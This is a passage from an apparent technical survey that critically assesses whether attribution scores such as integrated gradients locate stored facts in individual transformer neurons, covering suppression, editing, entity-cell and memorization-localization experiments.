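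Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, test all three properties in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each combination of a fact and a question format, such as an open question or multiple choice, they train a mask that selects a small set of neurons and attention heads. They then run three checks:

- **Necessity:** set the selected components to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on the target question.
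- **Sufficiency:** replace the name in the question with a placeholder, copy in the components' activations from the intact question, and measure how much accuracy returns.
- **Specificity:** repeat both interventions on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats.

For facts about countries' official languages, removing the components from OLMo-2 7B lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and other formats fell by at most 8%. Copying the activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The training penalized any effect on other facts and formats, so the experiment shows that separable components exist, but the formats could also share some.

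An attribution score describes a neuron's effect on the exact prompt used to compute it. A neuron that matters for a fill-in-the-blank sentence may hardly matter for a multiple-choice question about the same fact. It may also matter less if the model can reason before it answers. When Elhelo and colleagues removed the components selected for landmark locations in Gemma-2 9B, direct answers lost 20% to 72% of their accuracy, while answers after step-by-step reasoning lost 12% to 30%.

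*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that a single neuron can be sufficient. The researchers looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one name, such as Barack Obama, at the name's last token. In Qwen2.5 7B, they then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the X an average vector for named entities, and activated the missing name's neuron. They tested 109 questions for which the model normally had the right answer among its top five predictions. The right answer was still in the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when they activated no name's neuron or another name's neuron.

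The researchers chose the best activation strength for each name from a range of settings, which favored a positive result. Their test of necessity was also stronger than ablation, because multiplying activations by negative numbers, down to −3, pushed the model away from the name as well as removing support for it. By this test, 131 of 200 neurons had a substantial effect specific to their name. Results were weaker in the other six models. Nearly all the neurons were in the first six layers, at the name itself, so scores for activations at the blank cannot find them.

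### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

Dai and colleagues tested their lists by setting each fact's neurons to zero, and then by doubling their activations. They ran the same tests on the lists they had made by ranking neurons by activation. The table shows the average relative change in the correct answer's probability.

| Intervention | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
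| Set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

A relative fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which is often still high enough to make the answer the most probable one. The neurons therefore affect the answer, but the average doesn't show that they are necessary for it. It is also unclear how much the averages depend on answers to which BERT gave a low probability. If the researchers calculated a ratio for each prompt, a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 would count as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8.

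The suppression test is close to circular. The researchers chose neurons whose scores predicted a large drop when silenced, then silenced them and observed a drop. If they had computed each score by varying one neuron alone, then silenced only that neuron on the same prompt, they would have known the result in advance. The actual test had some chance of failing because it silenced about four neurons together, often from different layers, and used scores computed by varying a whole layer at once. The 29% drop shows that the scores are still useful despite these differences, but it adds little independent evidence about what the neurons do.

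Activation is also a weak baseline. It doesn't depend on the answer, so most of the advantage over it may come from using the answer's gradient at all. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for units inside attention heads. It compares the effect of ablating a unit with how well the unit's activation predicts the type of input, and notes that the two can give different results because they measure different properties.

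The BERT study omits two stricter comparisons. Multiplying each activation by its gradient, without integration, would show whether the 20 steps improve the scores enough to justify the extra computation. Ablating every neuron directly, at least for a sample of facts, would show how close the scores come to the effects they are supposed to estimate. Without these comparisons, the results support using the answer's gradient, but not integrated gradients in particular.

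Doubling provides somewhat more independent evidence than suppression, because the integral covers only activations between zero and the normal value. In the earlier invented example, a neuron with an activation of 3 raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.450 to 0.599, and doubling its activation would raise the probability to 0.731. The relative changes are −25% for suppression and +22% for doubling, much like the BERT averages, although this neuron only adds a constant amount per unit of activation to one word's score. Doubling could have failed if unusually high activations disrupted later layers, but we would expect any neuron with a steady effect on the answer to produce a similar change in the opposite direction.

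Probabilities can also shift while the model's choices stay almost the same. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used the same attribution method to find BERT neurons for grammatical number. Suppressing these neurons clearly shifted the probabilities of words such as "these" and "this", but reversed the model's preference for the grammatical form in at most 5.2% of cases. They conclude that the rest of the model still determines the final choice.

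Suppressing the top-ranked neurons can even make the right answer more likely. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that zeroing the 20 neurons ranked highest by integrated gradients raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points across 20 factual prompts. The probability rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell on only one. If a neuron has a positive score on the one-neuron path, removing it alone must lower the probability. The increase must therefore come from interactions between the neurons, from the use of whole-layer scores, or from a ranking that ignored the sign and included neurons with large negative scores. In any of these cases, large scores are no substitute for ablating all the listed neurons together.

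### Activity on web text

To test the neurons on new sentences, Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect text from the web. They found 210,217 passages that contained both the head and the tail of a fact, and replaced the tail, such as "Dublin", with a blank. For comparison, they took 266,020 passages retrieved by the head alone and replaced a random word with a blank, and they added a set of random prompts. They then measured the average activation of each fact's neurons at the blank.

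| Type of text | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Head and tail, with the tail hidden | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Head alone, with a random word hidden | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The activation-ranked neurons are highly active on all three types of text. Their average activation is only 0.16 higher on the first type than on the second, compared with a difference of 0.47 for the attribution-ranked neurons.

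This is the most independent of the tests on BERT. The researchers chose the neurons with short templates and measured their responses on ordinary sentences, so the result shows that those responses carry over to new text. But the test didn't measure the probability of the answer, so it gives no evidence that the neurons affect it.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The blank replaces the answer in the first type of text, but it can replace any word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever BERT expects a city would be active in the first and mostly inactive in the second, even if it has nothing to do with Ireland. Better controls would hide "Dublin" in sentences that don't mention Ireland, or hide a different city in sentences that do.

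The example sentences help a little, because the highest- and lowest-ranked ones contain the same two names. The neurons for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding averaged 3.58 on a sentence saying he was born in Shanghai and −0.31 on a phrase calling him a midfielder for his club, Shanghai Shenhua. The neurons evidently respond to more than the presence of both names. However, the blank in the second phrase is for part of a club's name, not a birthplace, so the neurons could still be responding to the kind of word BERT expects.

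### Changing and erasing facts in BERT

A practical use of the neurons would be to change what the model says. To replace an answer such as "Dublin" with another city, Dai and colleagues changed the value vector of each selected neuron:

$$v_i \;\rightarrow\; v_i - t + 8t'$$

Here $t$ is the word vector of the old answer and $t'$ is the word vector of the new one. They took ten facts per relation that BERT had learned. For each fact, they chose a random new answer of the same type and edited about four neurons.

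| Result of the edit | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer came first | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The edit replaced the original answer with a word other than the intended one in about 14% of cases, and left the prediction unchanged in just over half.

The comparison with random neurons is less informative than it looks. The edited neuron contributes $m_i(8t' - t)$ more to the residual stream than before, where $m_i$ is its activation. Ignoring later layers and normalization, this changes the score of the new answer by

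$$m_i\,(8\,t' \cdot t' - t \cdot t')$$

If the two word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 adds 4 to the new answer's score and subtracts 0.5 from the old one's. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 adds only 0.08. The edit works only through neurons that are already active, and many randomly chosen neurons have activations close to zero on any given prompt. The neuron's original value vector hardly matters, because the addition is the same whichever neuron is edited.

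A successful edit therefore shows mainly that the selected neurons are active when BERT has to predict the answer. A better comparison would be to edit the neurons with the highest activations. Those edits would probably insert the new answer often, but they would also insert it where it doesn't belong, because those neurons are active in nearly every sentence. The advantage of knowledge neurons would then be their more selective activity, which fits the results on web text.

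To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues set the value vectors of its 20 most frequent knowledge neurons to zero. They measured the effect as the change in perplexity.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 to 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 to 121.6 (+1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 to 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 to 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 to 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 to 125.3 (+4%) |
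| Place of work | 58.0 to 140.0 (+141%) | 138.0 to 151.9 (+10%) |

The effect is much larger on the chosen relation than on the rest. This is the best evidence in the study that a set of neurons can be fairly specific to a relation, but it doesn't show that they are specific to a single fact.

"Erasing" is too strong a word for this edit. Perplexity is the inverse of a typical probability (the geometric mean). If the researchers measured it on the answer word alone, as the high values suggest, the typical probability of a person's place of birth was 1 in 1,450 before the edit and 1 in 2,996 afterwards, so BERT held very little of this information to begin with. The probability for citizenship, which BERT predicted best, fell 27%, from 1 in 28 to about 1 in 38. The researchers also report no comparison with editing 20 other neurons, such as the 20 most active ones.

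### Editing larger models

The BERT results suggested that changing a few neurons might be enough to correct a model's facts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Editing Large Language Models* on two larger models, T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used two standard sets of edits, ZsRE, which is a question-answering dataset, and CounterFact, which replaces true answers with false ones.

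| Model and dataset | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to reworded prompts | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, ZsRE | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |

Success on the edited prompt ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%. On GPT-J, ROME, a method that rewrites an entire weight matrix in a feed-forward block, succeeded in more than 99% of cases on both datasets, so GPT-J could be edited by other means. This method's edits were still strong enough to change the model's output. On CounterFact, they gave GPT-J the intended answer less than 2% of the time but changed about 42% of the unrelated answers (last column).

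These numbers may not be a fair test of the original procedure. Yao and colleagues used another team's implementation with its default settings. Their appendix describes the edit both as adding scaled word vectors to the value vectors and as doubling the neurons' activations. Doubling would normally strengthen the old answer, so it isn't clear what the program did. The original edit also used a factor of 8 chosen for BERT, whose activations and word vectors differ in size from those of other models.

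Later evaluations were also discouraging. *EasyEdit* (2023), a toolkit that also contains Yao and colleagues' code, reports a success rate of 28.95% on ZsRE and suggests that the method may be better suited to smaller models or to attribution itself. According to *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), the edits lose almost all their effect even on direct questions. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) found that GPT-J's general abilities deteriorated after ten edits with either knowledge neurons or ROME.

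A failed edit is weak evidence against the scores, however. A neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" by 0.15 without being a good place to insert "Cork", because the score applies to the current weights, not to what would happen with new ones. Editing methods that don't rely on neuron scores can fail too. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), ROME's success rate on one group of facts fell from 0.83 for a single edit to 0.06 for 50 edits.

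### Suppression in more recent models

Suppression is a more direct test of the scores than editing, and it still has a clear effect in more recent models. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the group that studied language-independent neurons applied one of its earlier localization methods to PARAREL facts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. As in the BERT study, they measured the relative fall in the correct answer's probability. Zeroing selected features of sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the feed-forward block lowered this probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as zeroing the selected neurons. This implies that zeroing the neurons lowered it by about 45%.

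This is a larger drop than in BERT, but the lists of neurons may be longer. Chen and colleagues mention that a fact can involve 20 neurons or more, whereas the BERT lists had about four. Part of the advantage of features may come from the intervention. To remove a feature, the researchers replace the model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction, whose errors can also lower the answer's probability.

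Whole tasks involve many more neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) ranks neurons by attribution in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and suppresses them starting with the highest-ranked. Accuracy on legal tasks clearly declined once roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons were suppressed. It was close to zero with the top 0.5% suppressed, which is more than 2,000 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

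Such a collapse could also mean that the neurons are important for everything the model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies "keystone neurons" in Llama 3.1 8B, including units in attention. Removing them destroys the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks by only 5% to 41%. Removing neurons at random did damage comparable to removing the keystone neurons only when almost 10% of all neurons were removed.

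A keystone neuron could easily score highly for "Dublin", because the model cannot name any capital without that neuron. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones would make the result look even more convincing, since suppressing random neurons would do far less harm. Ruling out a keystone neuron also requires measuring how suppression affects unrelated facts and ordinary text, which the 45% figure for Gemma-2 does not cover.

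## Whether a high-scoring neuron stores the fact

The name "knowledge neuron" suggests that the neuron's weights hold the fact about Ireland's capital, and Dai and colleagues did take that view. Getting there from an attribution score requires three premises:

1. Changing the neuron changes the probability of "Dublin" (influence).
2. The neuron has this effect because of the fact about Ireland, not because of something more general, such as the grammar of the sentence (specificity).
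3. The information that links Ireland to Dublin resides in the neuron's own weights and doesn't reach the neuron from elsewhere in the network (origin).

The suppression and editing experiments on BERT support the premise about influence, give limited support for specificity, and don't address origin.

### What the score cannot detect

A neuron's score depends on its normal activation and on everything that comes after the neuron. What caused that activation makes no difference.

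Two hypothetical networks show why this matters. In network A, the vector entering the neuron's layer contains "Ireland" and "capital" but nothing that favours "Dublin". The neuron's key matches this combination, and its value vector favours "Dublin". In network B, an earlier layer has already added a weak "Dublin" signal to the residual stream. The neuron's key matches that signal, and its value vector strengthens it.

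If both neurons have the same effect on the output as the one in the earlier example, both score 0.149, but only the neuron in network A links Ireland to Dublin.

Whole-layer scores have the same limitation, because they also start from the recorded activations. Ablation doesn't distinguish the networks either, since setting the neuron to zero causes a drop of 0.149 in both. One could tell them apart by checking whether the vector entering the layer already favours "Dublin", or whether the neuron responds when "Dublin" is the answer for another reason, as in "James Joyce was born in __".

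Even in network A, the neuron holds only part of what the model needs, because earlier layers have to recognize "Ireland" and attention has to carry that information to the blank. The model may also store the link in more than one place if it has degenerate neurons, which can substitute for each other.

### The same search on grammar

Niu and colleagues tested specificity by running the search on grammar rather than facts. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". From 1,000 such pairs, they took the 283 distinct combinations of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun. They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences, which served as the equivalent of different wordings of a fact. Then they applied Dai and colleagues' selection procedure with the same cutoffs.

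Two BERT neurons stood out. Neuron 1,094 in layer 9 was on the list for every combination with "these" or "those". Neuron 2,096 in layer 10 was on the list for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". Neither neuron was on the list for the opposite grammatical number.

The shortness of these lists proves little, because the procedure adjusts the cutoff until a list has two to five neurons. Niu and colleagues therefore compared the final cutoffs. A neuron had to pass on 62% to 78% of the prompts in the six grammar datasets they show, and on 52% to 81% for six of the PARAREL relations.

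They also devised a measure that needs no cutoff. It scales each prompt's attribution scores to a vector of length 1, puts the $n$ vectors side by side in a matrix, and uses the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The measure is 1 if every prompt produces the same pattern of scores ($\sigma_1^2 = n$) and 0 if the patterns are all orthogonal ($\sigma_1^2 = 1$). Grammar and facts fell in the same range on this measure too, and the neurons for both were in the top layers.

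Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search hadn't used. Most singular words became more likely, and words that go with either singular or plural nouns generally changed little. The neuron evidently affects grammatical number in general, although suppressing it rarely reverses BERT's choice.

Suppressing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", an exception among the words that can go with singular or plural nouns. English allows "scattered rioting", but the word occurs more often with plurals, and Niu and colleagues attribute the drop to this difference in frequency. They conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", regularities in how words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

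Their second argument is that a model that has learned a fact should also apply it when the statement is reversed or a word is replaced with a synonym. If a model learned that the capital of Canada is Rome, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and an edit that changes its answer about toothache should also change its answer about tooth pain. They tested this with ROME, the method that rewrites a whole weight matrix. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, at least 96% of the edits worked on the original statement, but far fewer carried over to the reversed statement or the synonym. After one edit, GPT-2 XL advised people with a toothache to see a lawyer but people with tooth pain to see a dentist.

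The best reply is that a mechanism shared with grammar could still store facts. BERT also learned from text that "these" precedes a plural noun, and its weights must hold that information somewhere. If the search finds neurons for every kind of learned association, facts may be one of those kinds. Facts learned from co-occurrence can still qualify, because a model trained on text where "Ireland" and "Dublin" appear together thousands of times has no other way to learn the capital. Niu and colleagues accept that the weights store complex patterns, so part of the disagreement is about which patterns count as "knowledge".

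The failed edits have a similar explanation. A model may store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" as separate associations in separate weights. If so, changing only one of them would show that the edit was incomplete, but not whether the first association had a specific location.

The grammar experiment does weaken the premise that these neurons are specific. The search used four determiners, but the neuron it found also affects "scattered". A neuron found with prompts about Ireland's capital could likewise promote words that tend to appear near "Ireland". An equivalent test for facts would suppress the neurons for "Dublin" and check whether "Irish", "Joyce" and "Guinness" also become less likely.

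### High-scoring neurons that serve almost every sentence

Peter Balogh disputes the premise about origin in *Darkness Visible*. He argues that high-scoring neurons are like highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destinations. His evidence comes from the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model.

Balogh first sorted the block's 3,072 neurons by when they are active and what they add to the output. He calls 27 of them routing neurons. Seven are active on 79% to 91% of tokens and track general properties of the text, such as whether a clause is continuing. The other 20 are active mainly when the text is less predictable. They make common words such as "the" more likely, make unsuitable candidates less likely, or respond to clause and paragraph boundaries.

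He then ranked the neurons in this block by integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected from random selection. Eight particular neurons were in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the prompts. Balogh argues that neurons that stored facts should differ between answers as unrelated as "Paris" and "Jupiter". (He gives the overlap as 36.5 times the chance level, but his own figures imply about 41 times.)

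The overlap expected from random selection is easy to exceed here because routing neurons and high-scoring neurons both have large effects on the output. The two groups would overlap more than chance even if neither had anything to do with facts. Balogh concedes this in an appendix and considers the recurrence of the same neurons the more robust result.

His other experiments look for the facts themselves:

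- Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, as mentioned earlier, while ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points.
- For five pairs of countries, copying the top neurons' activations from one country's prompt to the other's never carried the capital over.
- For 160 factual prompts, he added up the contributions of the block's non-routing neurons, largest first. The right word reached the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly those with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". None of the 15 prompts about capitals succeeded, and "Paris" came no higher than 6,092nd for France.

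Balogh concludes that attention brings the answer into the residual stream and that the last block only strengthens or weakens it. Network B works the same way.

The 8-point rise would be less surprising if Balogh ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores, but he doesn't say whether he did. He explains the rise by saying that the neurons push the model toward function words and away from the answer. A neuron that does this should have a negative score, which suggests that he did rank by absolute value. If so, his top 20 included neurons that Dai and colleagues' procedure would have discarded, and the rise after removing them is consistent with those neurons' negative scores.

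Balogh also left out the filter for different wordings. Restoring it probably wouldn't have helped, because a neuron that scores highly for almost every fact will score highly for every wording of one fact. Comparing facts from different relations would expose such neurons. In BERT, that comparison supports Dai and colleagues, because two facts from different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT.

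The result comes from one author, one small model and 20 prompts. It covers only the last layer, where the model has almost finished its prediction, and Balogh found no comparable group of routing neurons in the other 11 layers. He accepts earlier evidence that middle layers promote correct answers. Still, his study shows that neurons with high scores can be ones that are used for nearly every sentence, so a high score alone can't establish that a neuron is specific to a fact or that the fact originates there.

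### Writing information into chosen neurons

Nobody knows where BERT stores the capital of Ireland, so a list of neurons can't be checked against a known answer. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) created a test with known answers. It used 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text.

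For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model and drew a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons across all layers. They trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model could recite the sentence. The average loss had to fall below 0.05, which means a typical probability of at least 95% for each correct token. All other weights stayed fixed, so any new information had to be in those vectors.

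A localization method then names a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer, and its recall is the share of the altered neurons that it finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{altered neurons that the method named}}{\text{all altered neurons}}$$

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. One uses the size of each neuron's contribution when the model runs normally ("activations"), and another ablates neurons one at a time ("zero-out"). Integrated gradients is the third, with all of a layer's activations rising from zero together, so these are whole-layer scores. The remaining two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They attach a multiplier to each neuron and train the multipliers to keep the sentence intact while switching off as many neurons as possible. For Hard Concrete the objective is

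$$\min_{m}\; \ell(x) + \lambda \sum_{l} R(m^{l})$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on sentence $x$, $m^l$ holds the multipliers for layer $l$, $R$ is a penalty for neurons left on, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

All five methods did far better than random guessing. Guessing 0.5% of the neurons finds about 0.5% of the altered ones, but when the researchers had altered 0.1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of them in three of the four models. Integrated gradients did about as well as zero-out and generally better than activations, but clearly worse than the two trained methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming. Across 24 combinations of model, number of altered neurons and list length, Hard Concrete had significantly higher recall than integrated gradients in 23, and Slimming did in all 24.

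High recall still allows many false positives. If a list has five times as many neurons as the researchers altered, at most 20% of the list can be correct, and at 80% recall 16% is. A neuron picked at random from such a list would usually hold none of the new sentence.

This is the best evidence that a high attribution score can be related to storage, because the researchers knew which weights held the information. However, they had guaranteed that the information was in feed-forward neurons. A harder test would be to write a sentence only into the attention weights and then score the feed-forward neurons. Some of those neurons would very likely still score highly because they help turn the retrieved words into a prediction, and these would be false positives.

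### Deleting what a model memorized by itself

Injected information may not resemble what a model learns in ordinary training, which doesn't confine changes to a random set of neurons. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second benchmark on passages the models had memorized from their training data, such as famous quotations, addresses and program code. They located the neurons for one passage, set them to zero, and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They then did the same for the other memorized passages. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing 0.5% of the neurons.

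| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target passage | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-out | −46.1 | −4.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

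Integrated gradients erased less of the target than the trained methods, but it did the least damage to other passages of the five methods. In Pythia 6.9B, its effect on the target was 6.6 times its effect on the other passages, compared with 3.9 times for Hard Concrete. By this measure, the neurons it found were more specific than Hard Concrete's, but less important.

The sets of neurons are much larger than in the BERT study, where Dai and colleagues listed about four neurons per fact. In GPT-2 XL, 0.5% of the neurons, excluding the lowest layer, is about 1,500 for a single passage. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy by about 41 points.

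Zero-out ranks neurons by the effect of removing each one, but it didn't find the set whose joint removal did the most harm. Chang and colleagues think the trained methods do better because they choose neurons together, while the others judge each neuron individually. Zero-out does judge neurons individually, but integrated gradients only partly does, because on the whole-layer path a layer's neurons change together, although each gets a separate score.

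Erasing one postal address with Hard Concrete also harmed other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may be too imprecise to separate these passages, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. Chang and colleagues can't tell which. If the neurons are shared, no method could find a neuron that stores only one passage.

One experiment used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to remove from GPT-2 XL, either from a single layer or spread over 47 layers. Spreading the removals erased much more of a memorized passage. Layer 1 was the only exception, but removing neurons there also badly damaged the model's memory of everything else. This implies that a memorized passage is distributed over many layers and that any one neuron holds at most a small part of it.

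Chang and colleagues point out that reciting a passage isn't the same as knowing a fact, because a fact can appear in many wordings. A passage of many tokens also probably needs more neurons than the single word "Dublin". These numbers are therefore a reason to be cautious about short lists of neurons, but not an estimate of how many neurons a fact takes up.

### One neuron per name

The strongest case for a compact location comes from the neurons that Yona and colleagues call entity cells, each of which responds to one name. They searched for these neurons without using gradients or answers. For each of 200 well-known names, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name, where models appear to retrieve many facts. They converted each activation to a standardized value $z$, using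 its mean and standard deviation on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with $z$ values of 9, 10 and 11 gets a score of about 122. One with values of 0, 10 and 20 has the same mean but scores only about 12, because its activation depends on the question in the prompt. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that name.

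The ranking doesn't use the model's answers, so the later tests of influence avoid the circularity of suppressing high-scoring neurons. In Qwen2.5 7B, multiplying Barack Obama's neuron by −3 lowered a normalized measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In the earlier test that activated a name's neuron at a placeholder, using several neurons instead of one hardly helped, working for 42 of 79 names rather than 41.

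Different forms of a name also often lead to the same neuron. The search found one neuron for "Barack Obama" and most of its misspellings, another for "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search on the version of the model trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 names had the same neuron as in the original model.

All this is good evidence that something is localized in the neuron, but it can't be the facts themselves. The neuron's value vector is the same whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace. The answers differ, so the links from Obama to Michelle and to Hawaii must be in other weights, which combine the neuron's output with the question. Yona and colleagues accordingly describe the neurons as access points to knowledge spread over other parts of the model. Under the definition of storage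 used here, the neuron may store the link between a name and the model's internal representation of the person, but not the link between the head and tail of a fact.

Some of the neurons may respond to a word rather than to the person or place it names. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, as do "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". In each case the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. A neuron for the word "Madrid" would therefore produce the same result as a neuron for the city.

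The finding also depends heavily on the model. The next table shows how many of the 200 neurons had a substantial effect specific to their name when suppressed, and how many of those could also restore answers when activated, with up to five neurons per name.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |
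| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 5 of 200 names passed both tests. These models may spread a name over many neurons, or the search may have missed the right neurons.

### What would count as storage

These disagreements persist partly because the researchers use different standards. Dai and colleagues conclude that a fact is stored in a few neurons if changing those neurons changes the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J got right, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in the prompt, restores the model's internal values at one place at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. Then they edited the facts with ROME at different layers.

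At layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients. But ROME worked more than 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, so if a successful edit proved that the layer stored the fact, nearly every layer would store nearly every fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model builds up in others.

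Niu and colleagues ask for much more than control. They expect a change to a stored fact to reverse the model's choice and to carry over to synonyms and the reversed statement. This standard is reasonable for knowledge but too strict for storage. A network that has learned only to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" would fail it, although its weights contain the association.

The experiments in *Darkness Visible* imply a third standard: the neurons should differ from fact to fact, removing them should make the answer less likely, and copying their activations to another prompt should transfer the fact. Failing these tests counts against storage, but the neuron in network B could pass all three without storing the fact. It responds only to a "Dublin" signal, removing it lowers the probability of "Dublin", and activating it in a prompt about France would make "Dublin" more likely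 there.

Chang and colleagues define a sentence as stored in the weights that training changed to accommodate it. This is the only one of these standards that refers directly to weights, and the only one that gives a definite right answer. This definition works because they controlled the training. In ordinary training, every batch of text changes almost all the weights a little, so the training history of a fact like Ireland's capital doesn't single out a few neurons.

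Showing that a fact the model learned by itself originates in a particular neuron requires evidence about both the neuron's input and its output. The vector entering the neuron's layer should represent "Ireland" and "capital" without already favouring "Dublin", and the neuron's output should favour "Dublin" over other capitals. If only "Ireland" in that vector is replaced with "France", the neuron should stop activating. Integrated gradients can help identify neurons to test this way, but the score provides evidence only about the output.

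## Where the scores go wrong in transformers

An attribution score can mislead in two ways. It may be a poor estimate of the integral that defines it, for example because the sum has too few steps. Or the estimate may be accurate, but the integral may not measure what the researcher wants to know. More computing time can reduce only the first kind of error.

### How many steps are enough?

Dai and colleagues used 20 steps per layer. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured how many steps BERT and the related model RoBERTa need to score the words of a text instead of neurons. Using text classifiers and 100 texts from each dataset, they compared the sum of the scores with the total that completeness requires. For the large version of BERT on news articles, 100 steps or fewer brought the sum within 5% of that total for more than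 60 of the texts, and 1,000 or fewer did so for 98. But some sums were still wrong by more than 700% at 5,000 steps.

The gradient along these paths was close to zero almost everywhere and very large in a few narrow stretches, so the result depended on whether a step happened to land in one. Suppose a probability rises by 0.9 while $\alpha$ goes from 0.51 to 0.53, and is flat elsewhere. The gradient in that stretch is 45. A sum with 20 steps misses it and gives 0, one with 25 steps hits it once and gives 1.8, and one with 30 steps gives 0 again. Makino and colleagues saw the same kind of jumping in real texts. (Their largest percentages may also reflect small denominators, since they divide the error by the change in output.)

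One sensible recommendation is to double the number of steps for each text until the error settles, but this checks only the sum of the neurons' scores. If one neuron's score is 0.05 too high and another's is 0.05 too low, the sum is still correct.

Later studies that also scale a model's input use many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, whose sums converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

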